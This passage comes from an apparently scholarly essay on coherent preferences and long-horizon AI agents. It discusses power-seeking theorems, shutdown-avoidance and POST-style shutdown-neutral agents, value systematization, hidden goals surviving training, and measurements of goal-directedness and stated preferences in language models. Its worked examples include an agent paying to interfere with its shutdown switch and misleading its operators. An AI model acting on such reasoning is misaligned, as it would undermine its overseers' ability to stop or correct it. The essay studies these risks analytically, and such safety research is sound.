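Some simple preferences violate the fifth condition. Suppose a courier robot drives to a village and back, and can take the hill road or the coast road each way. Its owner wants it to inspect both roads, so it should return by the one it didn't take out. A reward that depends only on the current leg and the road chosen can't express this preference, because the reward for each return road is the same whichever road the robot took out. Bowling and colleagues take an example with this structure from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), in which David Abel and colleagues prove that no reward of this kind can express certain tasks in certain environments. The paper also gives efficient algorithms for determining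 whether such a reward can express a given task.

As in the planning argument, the owner can avoid the problem by making the record part of the state. This adds few states when there are two roads. But if she wanted the robot to cover ten roads before repeating any, it would have to track which ones it had covered, and there are 1,024 possible records.

A utility function can't express a hard cap on average harm, even if it depends on the agent's whole history. Suppose a firm wants its robots to earn as much as possible while causing at most one accident a year on average. Plan A earns 5 with one accident, and plan B earns 8 with two, so the firm chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robots carry out the plan or stay in the depot all year, earning nothing and harming nobody. With the coin toss, A averages 2.5 and half an accident, while B averages 4 and one accident. Both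 are within the limit, so the firm now prefers B. This reversal violates the independence axiom, as Bowling and colleagues point out for goals of this type, so no expected utility over histories can represent the firm's preferences. A fixed penalty per accident would restore coherence, but it wouldn't guarantee that the robots stay within the limit.

Assuming a single discount factor restricts the model further. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but never climb. It values the low path at 100, the middle one at 0 and the high one at 50, and it also assigns values to routes that switch paths. No fixed discount factor fits all these values if the agent's state is just the path it is on. With a factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes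 would place the middle path above the high one. Pitis sees nothing irrational in the agent's values. From seven axioms he derives a formula like the one above, except that the discount factor may exceed 1 for some actions, provided that rewards are still discounted in the long run.

He also proves that for any such agent with a best policy, some ordinary reward function with a fixed discount factor makes the same policy best and gives it the right value. But this reward function may rank the inferior policies wrongly. That wouldn't affect a perfect planner, but a real agent with a distant aim almost never finds the best policy, so it must choose among inferior ones, where the simplified rewards may mislead it.

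### Power and the length of the horizon

Models of this kind have led to the much-discussed prediction that agents with very different goals will all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025) formulates this prediction carefully in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* In his model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. It has more power at positions from which it can bring about a wider set of lotteries over outcomes. Nothing is known about its goals except that it maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Every such function is possible, and swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally probable utility function.

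Suppose one door leads to outcome X and another to a choice between X and Y. If ties are negligible, half of these agents prefer Y and take the door with the choice. The rest can get X through either door, so they toss a coin, and in total three quarters of all agents take the door with the choice. If that door offered ten outcomes including X, 95 per cent would take it. Tarsney proves more generally that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to pick a position that offers everything another does and more.

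If the wider set extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk for it. Money could have this effect if it made every result easier to achieve. Tarsney also applies the idea to survival. An agent that is still running can usually produce the same effect as being off by doing nothing, so staying on keeps more possibilities open.

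His model has no variable for the horizon, but the horizon matters because gaining power usually means giving something up now for a later benefit. Suppose an agent can either produce one unit per step from the start or first spend ten steps building tools that double its output. Over 15 steps, it makes 15 units without the tools and 10 with them, while over 30 steps it makes 30 without and 40 with. The tools are worth building only if the horizon is longer than 20 steps. If the agent runs forever and discounts future output, they are worth building only if its discount factor per step is above about 0.933.

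Earlier theorems depend on the horizon in different ways. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour states that keep more options open. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that this result holds at every discount rate, whereas their further claim, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture about discount factors close to 1. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about agents avoiding shutdown also needs weak discounting. Even a fairly impatient agent may therefore prefer to keep its options open when it gives up nothing by doing so. A long horizon mainly affects how much the agent will give up to gain more options.

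Tarsney limits what his result can be used to predict by proving that we can't use any complete ranking of positions by power to predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose, for example, that there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

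| Agent's goals | Expected utility if it can rule one out | Expected utility if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers a position that protects it from the worst case, while one that is hard to please prefers a position with a better chance of the best. Neither position gives more power in a sense that predicts both choices. Most real options open some possibilities and close others, so the prediction that agents will seek power often doesn't apply. It applies best when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects it to be of little use when an agent has many rivals of similar strength.

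Thorstad has a deeper objection to arguments that count reward functions. He imagines replacing the state of being switched off with a large network of harmless states, in which an agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move around the network but never leave it. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, most reward functions would then favour entering the network. So either it is absurdly easy to keep powerful agents harmless, or we can't tell from these counts what agents will do. The objection is strong against comparisons that relabel outcomes, as Turner's theorem and two of Tarsney's four definitions of power do. It doesn't apply to the example of the doors, because the wider choice there includes the same outcome as the narrower one.

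Both kinds of argument still need a reason to think that what holds for random goals also holds for the goals agents actually have. Thorstad observes that more money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Tarsney doesn't claim that training produces anything like random goals. He is also sceptical of the argument that well-optimised agents must maximise expected utility, although his model assumes that they do.

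### Agents with no preference about when they stop

If most long-horizon agents would rather keep running, a designer might try to remove that preference. Making the agent exactly indifferent between stopping and continuing is fragile, because the slightest improvement to the longer history would make it prefer to continue. In 2025, Elliott Thornley, whose defence of incomplete preferences came up in the sure-loss argument, proposed making the agent's preferences incomplete instead. His agents have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent may strongly prefer one of two equally long histories, but it has no preference between histories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. In behavioural terms, Thornley means that the agent chooses at random between different lengths.

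Suppose an agent runs a factory and earns one unit a day. There is a 50 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off after day 60, and otherwise it runs until day 1,000. The agent can spend 5 units early on to interfere with the switch and cut that chance to 10 per cent.

| Option | Chance of stopping at day 60 | Total if it stops | Total if it continues | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
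| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 60 | 1,000 | 530 |
| Interfere | 10% | 55 | 995 | 901 |

An agent that maximises the expected total interferes. A POST agent doesn't, because it compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs, and interfering leaves it 5 units worse off in each. Interfering also makes a long run more likely, but the agent doesn't prefer a long run to a short one.

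POST covers only histories, not lotteries over them, so Thornley adds further conditions. The agent has preferences between two lotteries only if exactly the same history lengths are possible under both, as they are here. It must also not give up anything it values merely to shift probability between histories when it has no preference between them. An agent that meets these conditions leaves the switch alone.

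Some choices are better for one run length and worse for another. Skipping maintenance would save the agent 3 units before day 60, but the machines would stop for good after day 100. Its total would be 63 instead of 60 in a short run, and 103 instead of 1,000 in a long one. Thornley's main result, which he calls Neutrality+, covers such cases. Given POST and his other conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probability of each run length. It behaves like an ordinary maximiser that is certain it can't influence when it will be shut down.

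Let w be the fixed weight it gives to long runs. The values are then:

- Leave the switch alone and maintain the machines: 60(1 − w) + 1,000w
- Interfere and maintain: 55(1 − w) + 995w
- Leave the switch alone and skip maintenance: 63(1 − w) + 103w

Interfering is worse by 5 whatever w is, and skipping maintenance is worse unless w is below 1/300. So this agent maintains machines it may need on day 900, but won't accept a loss in order to be there then.

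Maximizing expected utility over histories cannot produce a POST agent's choices. Moving probability from one history to a better one always raises expected utility, but a POST agent never gains from moving probability between history lengths. A utility function that matched its preferences would have to give every short history the same value as every long one, which would make the function constant. Such agents can still avoid money pumps by remembering what they refused or keeping to a plan. In theory, then, a POST agent can plan competently over a long horizon even though its preferences are neither complete nor coherent in the sense used here.

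The protection depends on interference costing money. The agent would have no reason to avoid interfering if it were free, and would have a reason to interfere if doing so saved money as a side effect.

The most serious objection to POST is that it removes too much. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to be neutral in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time, collects coins and can press a button to postpone shutdown. Their training method leads agents to vary the length of their runs. The team scores agents on neutrality, which is highest when every available length is equally likely, and on usefulness, which compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

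Thorstad replies that an agent can be fully useful by this definition and still collect fewer coins than it could. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press the button and collect two coins in five steps. An ordinary agent always presses it and gets two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5, but it still counts as maximally useful because it does as well as possible at each length. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 while the ordinary agent got 100, and the gap has no upper limit. Thorstad compares the reasoning behind the definition to that of a tax-dodger who argues that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid.

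This is a real drawback for long projects, because staying in operation is often part of the job. Its size depends on what counts as shutdown. If a flat battery ends the history, a neutral agent won't give up anything to recharge. If only the operators' switch ends it, a run with a flat battery is a long history in which little gets done, so the agent has good reason to recharge. Under this second definition, the main loss from neutrality is the work that the agent could have done by overriding its operators, which Thornley wants it to give up. The loss in the gridworld would remain when people wanted a longer run and left the agent to arrange it.

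Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary. An operator's request to stop is evidence that continuing may do harm, so an agent that cares about people's preferences might want to stop. That may be right, but it assumes the agent has roughly the right values, and Thornley designed POST for cases where training has failed to produce such an agent.

### Utility that stops on a date

Another way to limit an agent's reach is to have it ignore outcomes after a fixed date. Such an agent can have coherent preferences, and its plans are consistent over time. It chooses differently from a POST agent in almost every case. The table gives four agents' expected gains from the two tempting actions in the factory.

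| Agent | Gain from interfering with the switch | Gain from skipping maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all 1,000 days | +371 | −447 |
| Counts up to day 100 | +11 | +3 |
| Counts up to day 70 | −1 | +3 |
| Neutral, with equal weight on both lengths | −5 | −447 |

An end date doesn't make an agent willing to be switched off before then. With a cut-off at day 100, the agent still interferes, because it loses 5 by interfering and expects to gain 16 from the extra days. Interference stops being worthwhile only if the cut-off comes before about day 73. Before the cut-off, the agent has the usual reasons to gather resources or mislead its operators, provided the benefit arrives in time. These reasons weaken as the date approaches, since there is less left to gain. However, the cut-off limits the agent's time rather than its number of steps, and a fast agent can take a great many steps in 100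 days.

The agent gives no weight to anything that happens after the date. It will take any loan that falls due on day 101 and run the machines until they break if that helps before the date. It has no reason to resist being switched off on day 101, or to make that easy. A helper program that it started on day 90 could keep running for years, and the agent would use no resources to stop it.

The date limits an agent's concern for later consequences less if its utility depends on expectations about the future. An agent judged by the sale price of the factory on day 100 cares about worn machines to the extent that buyers will notice them, so it might maintain the machines or hide the wear. Designers also have to keep the date fixed. Extending it by a day every day creates the moving horizon discussed under discounting, where an agent can put off its reward forever.

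### More plans than anyone can compare

All of these models give the agent as much computing power as it needs. Levine calls this a serious drawback, because an agent would have to update its beliefs exactly and compare an exponentially large number of histories. An agent with 50 optional projects can choose from about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ combinations. If the projects don't affect one another, it can decide on each separately, which takes 50 comparisons. If each project's value depends on which others go ahead, checking every combination at a million per second would take about 36 years.

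Better methods solve many problems of this sort, but not all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result from Camara (2022) against the feasibility of coherent maximisation. An agent with a utility function covered by that result must either use a rule that only approximates its aims or simplify the aims until it can maximise them, for instance by treating linked projects as separate. If it simplifies them, its choices may be perfectly coherent, but they serve a different utility function from the one it started with.

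Sums of rewards are popular partly because they let an agent work backwards through the states, as in the number game. But each thing the agent has to remember multiplies the number of states, so a long project with many interacting parts may bring back the original difficulty.

If exact coherence is impossible, one might settle for "approximately coherent", but the phrase has several possible meanings. One could count how many of an agent's choices fit some utility function. This count does not reflect how serious the exceptions are. An agent that makes 999 good choices out of 1,000 and wrecks the project with the last one scores better than an agent that makes ten trivial mistakes in 1,000. If any mistake is fatal, even an agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps.

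For agents with distant aims, a better measure of coherence is how much expected utility they lose overall compared with the best available policy. An agent could count as approximately coherent if this loss is small. The observer has to specify the utility function, the outcomes and the horizon beforehand, since otherwise some function will fit whatever the agent does. The permitted loss must also be small compared with the difference between good and bad policies. A loss of 5 is minor when totals range from 0 to 1,000, but if they range from 0 to 6, almost any behaviour would meet the standard. The limit should apply to the whole run, because small losses at each step can add up to a large one.

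This definition is hard to apply for the same reason that exact coherence is hard to achieve. An observer can prove that an agent has lost at least a certain amount by finding a better plan. To prove that it has lost no more than that, the observer needs a close upper limit on what the best plan could achieve, and for the hardest problems there may be no feasible way to find one.

A poor choice may also come from a false belief rather than from inconsistent preferences. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel that helps an observer infer an agent's beliefs. If the agent can handle a wide enough range of goals with many stages, the observer can recover the probabilities with which its actions change the environment from its policy alone. Even if the agent usually fails, the error in each recovered probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is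 the number of stages, so 100 times as many stages reduce the error about tenfold. The theorem applies when the observer already knows which goals the agent is pursuing. Levine notes that when both are unknown, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. An agent that skips maintenance may not care about day 900, or it may wrongly believe that the machines will last.

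## Whether training and reflection make agents more coherent

The designer of a formal model can write down an agent's utility function, but whatever preferences a large neural network has come from its training or from its later reasoning about what it wants. Even if coherence would help such an agent, training or reasoning would still have to produce it.

### A pressure of unknown strength

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2021, describes three ways the benefits of coherence could change agents. An agent may have reason to reform its own preferences, its makers may favour more coherent versions, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She analyses only the first and expects the others to be similar.

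In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the $5 one. Some utility function fits this behaviour, since the program might enjoy agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to keep her money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

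Shah showed that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace responds by comparing two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably drive off once they agree. In the same way, an agent with conflicting preferences may change even if an observer could describe its behaviour as coherent.

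Grace guesses that reform leaves an agent mostly unchanged but with fewer internal conflicts. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than come to value the exact sequence of trades it has made. It also becomes better at getting what it wants, because it no longer works against itself.

She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. People still make the inconsistent choices described by the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, although machines may be able to change more easily. In a 2023 survey cited by Anthropic, experts judged smarter entities to behave less coherently.

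The pressure to become coherent would be negligible for an agent that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, or that can't notice its inconsistencies, doesn't care about them or can't change itself. There would also be nothing to correct if the apparent inconsistency were a real preference, such as valuing red balls more on Tuesdays. The agent's owner could still want to change it if she had just refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then bought her one for $15 because it was Tuesday.

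Reform must also be worth the effort, and that depends on how many copies of the agent exist as well as on its horizon. The gym assistant wastes only $1 a week for a single user, but a million users would together lose $1 million a week, which gives its makers a good reason to fix it at once. Pressure towards coherence can therefore come from the makers even if the agent never examines itself.

### Simpler values with a wider reach

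Richard Ngo, in *Value systematization* (2023), describes how an agent's values might become both more coherent and broader. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to treat them as special cases of simpler values with a wider scope. Ngo compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity.

Suppose someone values honesty, loyalty to her friends and kindness to the people around her. She notices that all three usually make people better off and comes to see them as examples of a single value, the welfare of everyone. If telling the truth made people better off 95 of the last 100 times she did it, she would still approve of what she did those 95 times, but in the other five cases she would now lie. Ngo gives a similar example, in which someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian and starts lying whenever it is useful.

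Her choices may now be easier to predict from one principle, but she has lost something she used to value. She may not even have become more coherent. If she had always weighed honesty, loyalty and kindness at fixed rates, a utility function already represented her preferences. Their scope has certainly changed, and now includes strangers and perhaps people not yet born. She acquired these distant aims by tidying up her values, whereas in the planning argument an agent starts with distant aims and needs coherence to achieve them.

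Ngo worries that an AI system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematize these values into the goal of gaining power over the world. But a system that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might come to value benevolence in general, which would be a good outcome.

Ngo thinks the result depends on the balance between simplicity and conservatism, his term for preserving existing values and goals. Gradient descent, which trains a network by making many small adjustments to its weights, tends to find simple solutions, and developers often add penalties that strengthen this tendency. But small adjustments also change values slowly, and developers may deliberately keep a system stable. Ngo expects early advanced systems to be more conservative than people because they have less need to limit their use of memory and data. He notes that even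 people systematize their morals much more than their taste in food.

Simplicity can also make values narrower. If a system learns to value resources and then trains only in environments where money is the sole resource, valuing money earns just as much reward as valuing resources in general. If valuing money is simpler, the broader value may disappear.

A commenter objects that an agent has no reason to replace its values with a single simpler one. If it values X, Y and Z, and discovers that a single principle W generates all three, it still values X, Y and Z. It may use W as a shortcut in planning, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. To give up its old values, the agent would need a drive to systematize strong enough to override coalitions of them, and nothing guarantees that it would have one. The commenter adds that the human examples mostly involve people doing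 moral philosophy, which has little in common with gradient descent.

Ngo replies that the old values often give no clear answer. Someone may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, wrong to push a person into its path, and irrelevant whether one uses a lever or one's hands. He expects capable agents to find and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense. Another participant suggests that an agent could instead add exceptions, such as a rule that loyalty takes priority in one kind of case, as chess players refine their rules with experience.

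Exceptions can form a circle, if honesty overrides loyalty, loyalty overrides kindness and kindness overrides honesty. But the agent can break the circle by reversing one exception, without giving up any of the three values. In his reply, Ngo therefore explains why an agent would want to settle conflicts between its values, but not why it would replace them. The objection is weaker when applied to training, which can replace a system's values whether or not the system has a reason to agree. Ngo accepts that the whole idea is very speculative.

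### Values that depend on the situation

Other writers doubt that capable agents move towards a single ranking. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, by DragonGod, argues that neither people nor animals maximise one fixed utility function over states of the world, and that trained systems probably won't either. This argument is narrower than one against coherence in general, which also allows preferences over histories and changing utility functions.

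DragonGod's essay draws on shard theory, which holds that reinforcement strengthens whichever habits of thought are active at the time, and that these habits become active again in similar situations. On this view, values are context-dependent influences on decisions. For example, fear, play and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but people value them for their own sake. DragonGod describes the essay as low-confidence speculation.

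Values that depend on context can still be coherent. Someone who wants coffee at breakfast and wine at dinner has no conflict. As with the hospital's wards, problems arise when different situations draw on the same resources. If an assistant pays $60 to save an hour when it books flights, but spends an hour to save $20 when it shops, each pair of these choices wastes $40. Long projects create another problem, because a new situation may activate a different value before the project is finished.

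One commenter on the essay accepts much of this picture, and predicts that agents will resolve explicit inconsistencies in what they care about most but won't want to become utility maximisers in everything, because that would require changes their present preferences oppose. This seems the most plausible view of reflection. It also fits Grace's argument, since the pressure to become coherent is strongest where inconsistency wastes a lot. The assistant, for example, might settle on one price for an hour and leave its other values alone.

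Another commenter points out that agents that do not modify themselves could still build utility maximisers. DragonGod answers that people can program such maximisers only for simple virtual environments, and that capable systems come from search-like processes such as training. The commenter replies that one can always put a trained mind inside a loop that evaluates plans against a fixed goal, though the system would be inefficient at first. The system's coherence would still depend on whether the trained mind judged the same outcome the same way at every step.

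### What long training episodes reward

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task, from its start to the last reward. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to higher total reward within the episode, which favours choices that fit together. In the earlier example of the field, selling the seed brings in 5 at best. Suppose that after sowing, the system harvests with probability p and otherwise lets animals graze the crop. Sowing then earns 9p + 4(1 − p) on average, which is better than selling once p exceeds 0.2. As the system sows more often, it gets more practice at harvesting, so each habit strengthens the other.

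Longer episodes extend this effect over more steps, unless discounting makes the later rewards negligible. Training also corrects an inconsistency only if it comes up often enough and reduces the reward. A system that would abandon the harvest in a situation that never arises in training can keep that flaw.

Long episodes directly reward consistent action up to their end, but not concern for anything later. Suppose an episode ends with the harvest, and one system values only this year's income while another also values next year's soil. If protecting the soil doesn't reduce this year's income, both score 9 and training doesn't distinguish between them. If it reduces income by 1, the system that protects the soil scores 8, and training discourages protecting the soil.

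Concern for distant consequences could still survive training. A system might behave well in training so that it can pursue another goal afterwards, and Ngo notes that it could earn as much reward as one that shared its developers' aims. But he suggests that training might eventually remove the hidden goal if that goal rarely affected the system's actions and a direct motive to behave well were simpler.

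Ngo has a further reason to expect aims that reach beyond training. A system that values only high reward has no clear goal once nobody is giving rewards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that it could care about the reward it would get if its present episode were part of the training data. Ngo thinks this leaves too many cases unclear, such as when the system's own actions affect whether developers train on the episode. He expects systematization to favour values that make sense both in training and outside it. But this prediction relies on the same uncertain drive to systematize, and an agent could also lack preferences about what happens later.

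A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* expects reinforcement learning to give a system sharper aims than training on text prediction does, though not necessarily aims that are more consistent across contexts. A text predictor gets feedback on every word, so its implied aims are broad and extend only to its next output. Reinforcement learning usually gives feedback less often and leaves more ways to earn it.

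### Scoring trained and random policies

*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024) reports an attempt to measure such differences, in a project that Ngo mentored. One can pick a policy at random, or pick a reward function at random and then a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's coherence score is the probability of getting it from a reward function divided by the probability of getting it directly. Since nobody can check every reward function, the researchers trained classifiers to guess which method had produced each policy. If both methods are used equally often and a classifier gives an 80 per cent chance that a policy came from a reward function, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

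The experiment used 10,000 small random worlds, each with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had an action that left the agent where it was. Half the policies were optimal for random rewards and half were random. The best clue to which kind a policy was came from how often it stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach from those it visited. This makes sense because random policies often stay in states that an optimal policy would leave for more reward.

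These policies came from exact calculation, so the result doesn't show that training produces coherence. The result also depended on the structure of the worlds. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, report that in worlds with random transition probabilities, the optimal policies for 10,000 reward functions were spread almost evenly, with the most common policy appearing only one to three times. In such worlds, being optimal for some reward function hardly distinguishes a policy from a random one.

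Xu and Rivera then studied trained policies in a simulation where a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger. They trained 50 policies with random rewards in every state and 50 with random rewards in only 1 per cent of states, reasoning that sparse rewards require looking further ahead. Their classifiers distinguished the two groups. They also built classifiers to separate reward-trained policies from random ones, and tested how well the ratings carried over to new policies.

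| Policies tested | Expected rating for goal-directedness | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ordinary taxi task | High | High |
| The same, with a search through possible future moves | Higher | About the same, with less confidence |
| Trained, with about half the actions that stay put replaced by moves | Lower | Higher |
| Trained, with 70 to 80 actions changed so that the taxi gets stuck in loops | Lower | About the same |

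A policy that drives in circles should not score as well as one that delivers passengers. Xu and Rivera also changed every action in a way that left the taxi stationary wherever it had been stationary before, and the rating stayed the same. They concluded that the classifiers were probably detecting how often a policy kept the taxi stationary. An earlier post, *measuring coherence and goal directedness in rl policies*, had reported that the classifiers correctly judged new cases, but the paper calls the evidence inconclusive.

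Xu and Rivera also checked Wentworth's version of the Bellman condition, which assumes no rewards along the way. The average gap between each stored value and the discounted best value at the next step grew during training. This doesn't show that the values became less coherent, because the taxi loses one point for each ordinary move, so even perfectly learned values should have a gap of 1 for those moves. If the stored values all started at zero, as they usually do, the gap would also start at zero and grow as the system learned. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the comparison was probably unfair and that the no-reward assumption is very strong.

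In their last experiment, they trained versions of Llama 2, a language model released by Meta in 2023, on maths problems. Some versions got feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), others on one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could distinguish these versions, even after the models had trained on a second set of problems. The classifier detected how much feedback a model had received, but the experiment did not show that models with less feedback had more distant goals.

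### Better measures and what they miss

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a more direct measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It is how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some level of skill, than by assuming that it acts at random. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse gives its moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a model that assumes random moves. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If it always went to the cheese, it would score 0.69.

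In a small gridworld with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues replaced a good policy's choices with random ones, and the score fell towards zero as the random share rose from 10 to 90 per cent. The score for the stated goal also fell when they made that goal easier to reach, because success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit when many policies would succeed.

They prove that an agent that is goal-directed about next week must appear at least as goal-directed about tomorrow, provided that it can affect next week only through tomorrow's state. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-range aim without waiting for its result. But an agent that is goal-directed about tomorrow may care about nothing after it. For the same reason, goal-directed behaviour within a training episode doesn't show whether a system cares about what happens after the episode.

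The score also depends on what the observer measures. If the goal can be about the policy's own actions, any policy that never acts at random gets the highest possible score, which is Shah's objection again. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be too pessimistic for comparisons where the observer fixes the goal and the outcomes beforehand, but it is a good reason not to use a single score for all purposes.

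*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests why training without outside feedback might favour simplicity. It argues that the methods language models use to improve their own answers, such as debate, all select for behaviour that is easy to compress and whose parts help to predict one another. This resembles the simplicity Ngo has in mind, but it applies to a model's behaviour as a whole. A model that always preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would be highly predictable, but its preferences would still be incoherent.

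Recent tests of language models try to separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does on block-stacking tasks with how well it could do if it fully used its abilities. A model that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still get full marks for goal-directedness if it fully uses the abilities it has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also decodes, from inside the model, its beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead, then checks whether its actions fit them. This comes closer to what Grace's argument requires, because it compares behaviour with something inside the agent. Even so, a model that fully uses its abilities to build a tower may have no preference about what happens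 to the tower afterwards.

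## Experiments on the preferences language models state

One way to find out whether a model cares what happens to the tower is to ask it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models questions of this kind, though an appendix lists 33. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B", a method called forced choice.

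Two later studies use the same method on narrower questions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tests 30 models on choices between investments that pay out at different dates. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tests 12 models on choices between portfolios with different returns and risks. Neither repeats the test with 500 outcomes, but both include models released after that test, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the first study and Claude 4.6 Sonnet in the second.

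### From single letters to a utility function

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs that looked close and on outcomes they had rarely compared. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is

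P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y)/√(σₓ² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time.

To test the fit, they checked whether these utilities predicted answers held back from the fitting. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam they used to measure capability. They also trained simple classifiers to read the utilities from the models' internal activity. In the larger models, these classifiers predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities, which suggests that the ranking is not just a product of the fitting method.

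The fitted utilities reflect how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's come from choices between lotteries, so the two need not agree. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of their outcomes, and found that the gap was smaller in more capable models. They found the same pattern when they left the probabilities unstated, for instance in comparing a Democratic victory in 2028 with the possible victories of individual candidates.

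They also measured how often preferences were circular. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from choosing at random in each pair. The low rate is impressive, but 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of 0.5 per cent would leave more than 100,000 circular ones. Many of the triples are also easy to rank, since any model with a rough sense of good and bad will prefer, for example, a kayak to an asteroid strike.

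Buchanan and Foster tested harder cases, since their portfolios differed only in expected return and risk. When a model chose A over B and B over C, they checked whether it also chose A over C. Eleven of the twelve models did so in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, but Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in only 86 per cent. Some of its failures may be noise, because the majority of 25 answers per comparison can be wrong when a model is nearly indifferent. Circular preferences therefore remain fairly rare with newer models and a different kind of option.

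### When the order decides

Both teams had to correct for the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference in a format that has no answer for it. Their main evidence is that the utilities fit much better when they count a model that always answers "A" as split evenly between the two options.

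Buchanan and Foster's results partly support this. In seven models with public weights, position never decided the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It decided 14 per cent of choices when the portfolio with the higher return was also riskier, and 42 per cent when a fitted utility function rated the portfolios about equally.

But averaging over both orders hides a way to exploit the model. Suppose the model holds portfolio X and values portfolio Y so similarly that it picks whichever is listed first. A trader offers it a choice between Y minus a small fee and X, listing Y first, and it takes Y. The trader then offers a choice between X minus another fee and Y, listing X first, and it takes X. The model has its original portfolio back but has paid two fees. After averaging, it would count as indifferent between X and Y, and no cycle would appear in its preferences.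 A cycle rate below 1 per cent therefore does not measure how safe a model is from money pumps, at least when the other party controls how the options are presented.

Buchanan and Foster's own figure of 14 per cent for real trade-offs contradicts their claim that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are identical. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, being listed first has about the same effect as an extra 4.5 percentage points of expected return, a rough figure that comes from dividing their estimate of the position effect by their estimate of the effect of returns. This rose to about 14 points when the model explained its reasoning before choosing. Reasoning also made the bias larger in two of the three other models they tested this way, and reversed its direction in the third.

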